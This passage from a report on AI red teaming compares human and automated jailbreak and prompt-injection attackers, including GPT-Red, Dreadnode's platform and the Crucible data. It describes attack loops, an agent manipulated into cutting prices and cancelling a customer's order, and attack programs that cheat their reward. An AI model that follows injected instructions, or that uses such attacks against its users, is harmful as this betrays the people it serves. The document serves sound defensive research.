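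The failures that remained were less blatant and more often implied an injury than described one. Attackers may have moved to a different kind of weakness, or they may have been finding subtler examples of the same kind. Ziegler and colleagues rated how severe the failures were but did not sort them by the weakness behind them. They also studied a small filter with a narrow task, so the halving may not apply to a modern chatbot with several layers of safeguards.

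Finds per hour can fall even when the number of undiscovered weaknesses stays the same. In the earlier model of a team, the generalist makes 0.15 finds an hour, spread evenly over three families. If defenders completely fix the first family she finds, her rate falls to 0.10 because she can no longer make repeat finds in that family. She is as likely as before to find each of the other two.

Repairing the target during the exercise might even lead to the discovery of more new families of jailbreaks, because an attacker whose favourite trick has stopped working must try something else. Partway through their first round, Ziegler and colleagues switched their contractors to a partly retrained filter to get more varied examples. A bounty that leaves its target unchanged for weeks lets people keep using what works. Frequent repairs would discourage that, but they would also make it harder to compare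 the first week's results with the last week's.

The government institutes' work with OpenAI and Anthropic fits both readings. The UK institute found OpenAI's safeguards harder to beat after months of repairs, but it repeatedly broke a later model, GPT-5.6. Neither company has published a count of families by round, which defenders would need to tell whether they are running out of weaknesses or only out of easy attacks.

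### Is an informed test realistic?

A red team can receive a developer's design documents, weekly meetings with its engineers and an account that the developer has promised not to ban, none of which a criminal would have. A jailbreak that depends on these advantages may therefore reveal little about what could happen in public. OpenAI makes this point about its work with the UK institute, saying that some of the institute's findings would be much harder for malicious users to reach.

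The usual reply is that such a test gives a cautious estimate. If a well-informed team needs 50 hours to find a jailbreak, someone of equal skill with less information should need longer. Clymer and colleagues build their safety case on this reasoning. Their red team should be more skilled than the novices it stands in for and have at least the same access, including to the internet, other AI models and black markets for jailbreaks. It may also attempt the harmful requests in any order, although a real attacker would need the answers in a useful sequence.

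To avoid wasting the red team's time, the developer simulates bans instead of enforcing them. It tells red teamers when they would have lost their accounts and adds a penalty to their recorded hours. A second team works out how long it takes to get a new account, and this sets the size of the penalty. An estimate based on these hours can then include the effect of bans.

The reply works for one attacker but is weaker for all attackers together. Suppose an informed team finds nothing in 300 hours, which by the 3/T rule puts its discovery rate below about 0.01 an hour. If its information made it ten times as fast as outsiders (an invented figure), their rate is below 0.001 an hour. Outsiders who together spend 10,000 hours on the model could still find as many as ten jailbreaks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, recommends giving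 red teams extra advantages because a bad actor may put in much more effort. Full knowledge of the safeguards, or a deliberately weakened version of them, then makes up for the red team's shorter hours. A developer that relies on these advantages for that purpose can't also count all of them as a margin of safety.

Giving testers inside information is also cautious only if it speeds up their search without narrowing it. If a briefing leads every tester to the chemical-weapons filter, the team may find jailbreaks there sooner than any outsider would but miss an easy one elsewhere. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. The daily contact Anthropic describes makes this separation harder, even when the testers work for a government.

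Defenders could get some of the benefits of both approaches by splitting a red team at random and giving only half of it the documents and scores. Both halves would attack the same version for the same number of hours. The difference in their speed would show how much the information helps, and so how cautious an informed team's estimate is. If only the uninformed half found a family of jailbreaks, that would suggest the briefing had steered the other half away from it.

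## Human teams working with automated attackers

Some programs can now carry out a whole attack on a language model, including revisions, without anyone typing a prompt. A red team that uses one has to work out what its people should do instead, and whether they still find weaknesses that the program misses.

### How an automated attacker works

Most automated attackers run in a loop. An attacking model proposes an input, the target replies, and a judge, usually another model, scores the reply. The attacking model then revises its input based on the score and tries again, until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

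*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacking model against an OpenAI model, first in a series of independent attempts and then with the attacker learning from each reply before trying again. With the same number of attempts, the attacker broke the target more often when it could learn from the replies, and this advantage grew as the number of attempts rose.

The loop depends on the judge that scores each reply. Suppose the bakery chain runs an automated attacker overnight, with a judge that counts any reply containing quantities and oven temperatures as a leak. Invented recipes score as well as the real one, so the program learns to elicit them and reports 400 leaks by morning. A pastry chef who reads twenty of these replies can tell that the judge is counting invented recipes as leaks.

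However, a more capable judge does not necessarily lead to better attacks. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) kept the attacking model the same and changed the judge. The share of harmful requests that the attacker got answered within 25 attempts hardly changed. More capable judges were only better at picking out the most promising attempt, which a team can also do after the attack has finished.

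### What people do instead

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes Dreadnode's automated red-teaming platform, in which people write almost no attacks. A staff member states a goal in ordinary English. An AI agent then chooses among more than 45 attack methods, writes and runs the code, scores the replies and drafts a report. The staff member reviews the results, can overrule the automated severity ratings, and decides what to attack next. Dreadnode claims that this reduces weeks of work to hours, and reports a success rate of about 85 per cent against a single model, Meta's Llama Scout.

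People also have to decide what counts as a fair attack. A program rewarded for every success may cheat, such as by altering part of the system that no real attacker could reach. Wallace and colleagues let their attacker change only one thing that the target would read, such as a single search result, and gave it no reward for attacks that broke the rules.

People are also needed to check the models that grade replies, since these can be fooled just as the targets can. For this reason, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, confirmed all their automated attacks by hand. They also had people rule on disputed results in a competition for human attackers, after finding errors in the automatic scoring.

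Inventing new approaches may be the hardest part of red teaming to automate. Nasr and colleagues point out that the best attacks on image-recognition systems usually came from a person who studied a particular defence and wrote code to search for ways to defeat it. A red team organised this way needs fewer people to write prompts, but it still needs attack specialists to devise new methods and subject specialists to check what the judge accepts.

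### People and programs on the same targets

Much of the research comparing human and automated attackers concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The attacker usually wants to make the agent act against its user, whereas someone who jailbreaks a chatbot usually wants its help. Skill at one may not carry over fully to the other.

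Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted automated attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

The researchers also held an online prompt-injection competition with more than 500 participants. The top seven shared $14,600, and whoever found the shortest successful attack on a challenge won another $200. Participants did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

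Human participants and an automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69 per cent, with up to 800 queries for each. But the search was run only once on each combination, while the human figure counts a success by any participant, and there were often hundreds. If 100 people each had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 99 per cent of the time.

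Individual results were much closer. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75 per cent, about two combinations more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues add that people put different amounts of effort into different combinations, and that the search's results varied a lot between runs, so running it several times might have raised its score considerably. The competition is good evidence that a large crowd can break what one run of a program cannot, but it provides little evidence about whether a typical red teamer is better than the program.

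In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges on Crucible, Dreadnode's public practice site, where many challenges involve getting a model to reveal a secret. Users who relied entirely on programs solved 76.9 per cent of the challenges they tried, compared with 63.1 per cent for those who combined programs with manual work and 47.6 per cent for those who worked only by hand.

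Users with some automation did better than manual users on 25 of the 30 challenges, so easy challenges do not explain their lead. Persistence might explain it. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones eight, so a visitor who gave up after a few messages counts as a failure of the manual method. People who can write an attacking program may also be more skilled already. Mulla and colleagues had to infer who was using a program, mainly from the timing, number and content of the messages, and think they probably mislabelled some manual work as automated.

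Successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues warn that this comparison is also biased, because people don't write programs for challenges they can solve by hand in a few minutes.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, is the most powerful automated attacker that a developer has publicly described. OpenAI built it to find weaknesses, mainly to prompt injection, and to supply attacks for training its own models. GPT-Red trained against a varied group of defending models. It earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted and still finished their original task. OpenAI says the training used as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which refine a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

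OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports a test on a copy of an earlier prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and human red teamers in 13 per cent. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how it combined different people's results, which can change the human figure a great deal, as the competition run by Nasr and colleagues shows. Practice against the target accounts for some of the gap. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model, roughly matched the human red teamers when it wrote a single attack, and did better when it could try its attacks on the target first. GPT-Red did better still, so its special training seems to have helped too.

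| Comparison | People | Program | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 29 combinations | 100% together, 75% for the best individual | 69% | Not tested |
| Mulla and colleagues, 30 challenges | 47.6% | 76.9% | 63.1% |
| OpenAI, copy of an earlier competition | 13% | 84% | Not tested |

The results differ partly because the attack programs were different. Nasr and colleagues used a general search method, while OpenAI trained an attacker on a scale that few organisations could afford. None of the three comparisons gave people and programs equal budgets. According to Panfilov and colleagues, 2025 research from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, also showed that the most capable attacking models do about as well as experienced human red teamers.

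OpenAI also set GPT-Red against a working product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. Staff chose three goals and gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 to sell at that price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the machine's maker.

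OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself so that malicious users don't gain its attacking skills. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, says the company considers it too dangerous for anyone else to use. The precaution is reasonable, but it prevents outside researchers from repeating the comparison between GPT-Red and people.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are typed into the chat, now succeed against the model only 0.05 per cent of the time. Because the model trained against this attacker, the figure mainly shows that the training worked, not how the model would fare against a different attacker. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.6 repeatedly before its launch, although they used a different kind of attack from the one GPT-Red mainly trained on. OpenAI says it will continue to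 use human and third-party red teams.

### Will people fall behind?

Panfilov and colleagues predict that human red teamers will become less effective as models improve. They removed the safety training from 22 models so they would agree to attack, then tested each against up to 29 target models, for more than 600 pairs. Each attacker used four automated methods to try to get its targets to comply with 50 harmful requests, and the researchers kept the best method's result for each pair.

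Capability was measured by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to psychology. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores were generally harder to break. Success fell sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's.

To describe this pattern, the researchers converted each score $p$ to a scale that stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent:

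$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The capability gap $\delta$ is the attacker's converted score minus the target's. For a typical target, the share $s$ of requests that the attacker gets answered follows

$$\operatorname{logit}(s) = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79.$$

Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human red teamer would score 89.8 per cent on the exam. By their formula, this person would succeed on about 64 per cent of requests against a target that scores 80 per cent, on about 31 per cent against an equally capable target, and on about 11 per cent against one that scores 95 per cent.

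This study tested no human attackers, so its forecast assumes that people perform like models with the same exam scores. There are reasons to doubt this. The attacking models' success was more closely related to their scores in social sciences such as psychology than in technical subjects, which suggests that persuasion matters, and exams measure persuasion poorly. Panfilov and colleagues also acknowledge that people learn as they go and reuse a trick that worked on one request on others. Discovering a new method makes someone a better attacker without changing their exam score.

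In an early test with real people, Anthropic's 2022 exercise, Ganguli and colleagues had crowdworkers attack four types of model in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). Models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to break as they grew. The other three types, including one merely instructed to behave well, showed no such trend. This suggests that greater capability alone is not enough to defeat human attackers.

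The safety training therefore seems to have mattered more than size. Panfilov and colleagues' own data contain a similar exception. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted, probably because of how Meta had trained them.

The UK institute's results fit the forecast better, since its experts needed much longer to break newer models. But the experts still succeeded, and developers were strengthening their safeguards over the same period, so the increase in time can't be attributed to capability alone.

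The forecast is most plausible for people who work unaided and keep using the same methods. A red teamer who directs a capable attacking model can improve whenever that model does. Training can also make a model a far better attacker than its general ability would suggest, as GPT-Red's lead over GPT-5.5 indicates. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their exam-based measure might miss such an improvement.

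### New families or more examples

Success rates cannot show whether automated attackers find new jailbreak families. The clearest claim that one has done so comes from OpenAI, which says that an early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of prompt injection the company had not seen before. These attacks worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI is right, at least one automated attacker can find a new family, but one example doesn't show how often this happens.

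GPT-Red's training may encourage varied attacks. When the defenders learn to resist an attack, it stops earning a reward, and the attacker has to find another. Most automated attackers work against a fixed target, so they lack this pressure to abandon a method that works.

Other studies mostly find that automated attackers reuse known ideas. Nasr and colleagues saw no completely new strategy among their automated search's successful attacks, though they describe this as an impression rather than a systematic count. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, observe that attackers that learn by trial and error tend to settle on a narrow range of successful attacks. One earlier system found only a few dozen new tactics over many trials.

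Zymet and colleagues at the bank Capital One tried to widen the range of attacks by starting from human ideas. They drew on about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 jailbreak tactics that other researchers had collected from the internet. A small learning program chose which requests and tactics to combine, favouring combinations similar to those that had worked and sometimes trying unfamiliar ones. An attacking model then turned each combination into an attack.

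In 10,000 attempts on Meta's Llama-3-70B, random combinations succeeded 876 times, the most aggressive version of the learning program 4,500 times, and a more exploratory version 1,552 times. Zymet and colleagues report that their method also made successful attacks more varied. They judged variety by the number of different requests used and by how similar the attacks were in meaning. Neither measure counts jailbreak families, and people had supplied every tactic.

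Panfilov and colleagues write that human and automated attackers found different kinds of jailbreaks in earlier research. Programs with access to a model's internal workings found effective inputs that look like nonsense and that people seldom discover. People found several strategies that automated methods did not find on their own, and these often worked on many models. If this pattern holds, a red team with only one kind of attacker will predictably miss some jailbreaks that the other kind would find.

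### Do mixed teams do better?

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise strategies and programs carry them out, but in their data, users who mixed manual and automated work solved fewer challenges than those who used only programs. Some of the mixed group may have turned to a program because they were already stuck, in which case that group faced harder problems. The data can't show whether the same people would have done better or worse with a program alone.

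Two experiments described earlier offer better evidence that programs help people. Redwood Research's contractors found failures faster with a tool that suggested which words to change, and a program turned nearly all of the failed attempts from Yu and colleagues' experiment into successes. Neither experiment had a program attack the same target without human help, so neither shows how much the people contributed. The success of the experts who used automated tools to break Anthropic's two-stage filter doesn't show this either.

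The earlier model of a team shows when combining people and programs should help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program finds two of three jailbreak families at a rate of one an hour each but can never find the third. A human generalist finds each of the three at a rate of 0.05 an hour. Both work for 20 hours.

| Attackers | Expected families found |
|---|---|
| Generalist alone | 1.90 |
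| Program alone | 2.00 |
| Both, without coordination | 2.63 |
| Both, with the generalist avoiding the program's two families | 2.95 |

The last row assumes the generalist can spend all the time she saves on the third family, which triples her rate there. If the program could find all three families at one an hour, she would add almost nothing, however skilled she was. Her value to the team depends on what the program misses, which her own success rate does not measure.

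A red team could run its automated attacker first, sort the successful attacks into families and tell its human testers which families to skip. However, the testers might adapt the attacks they are shown. A short description of each weakness, without the attacks, might save them from repeating the automated attacker's work without encouraging them to imitate it.
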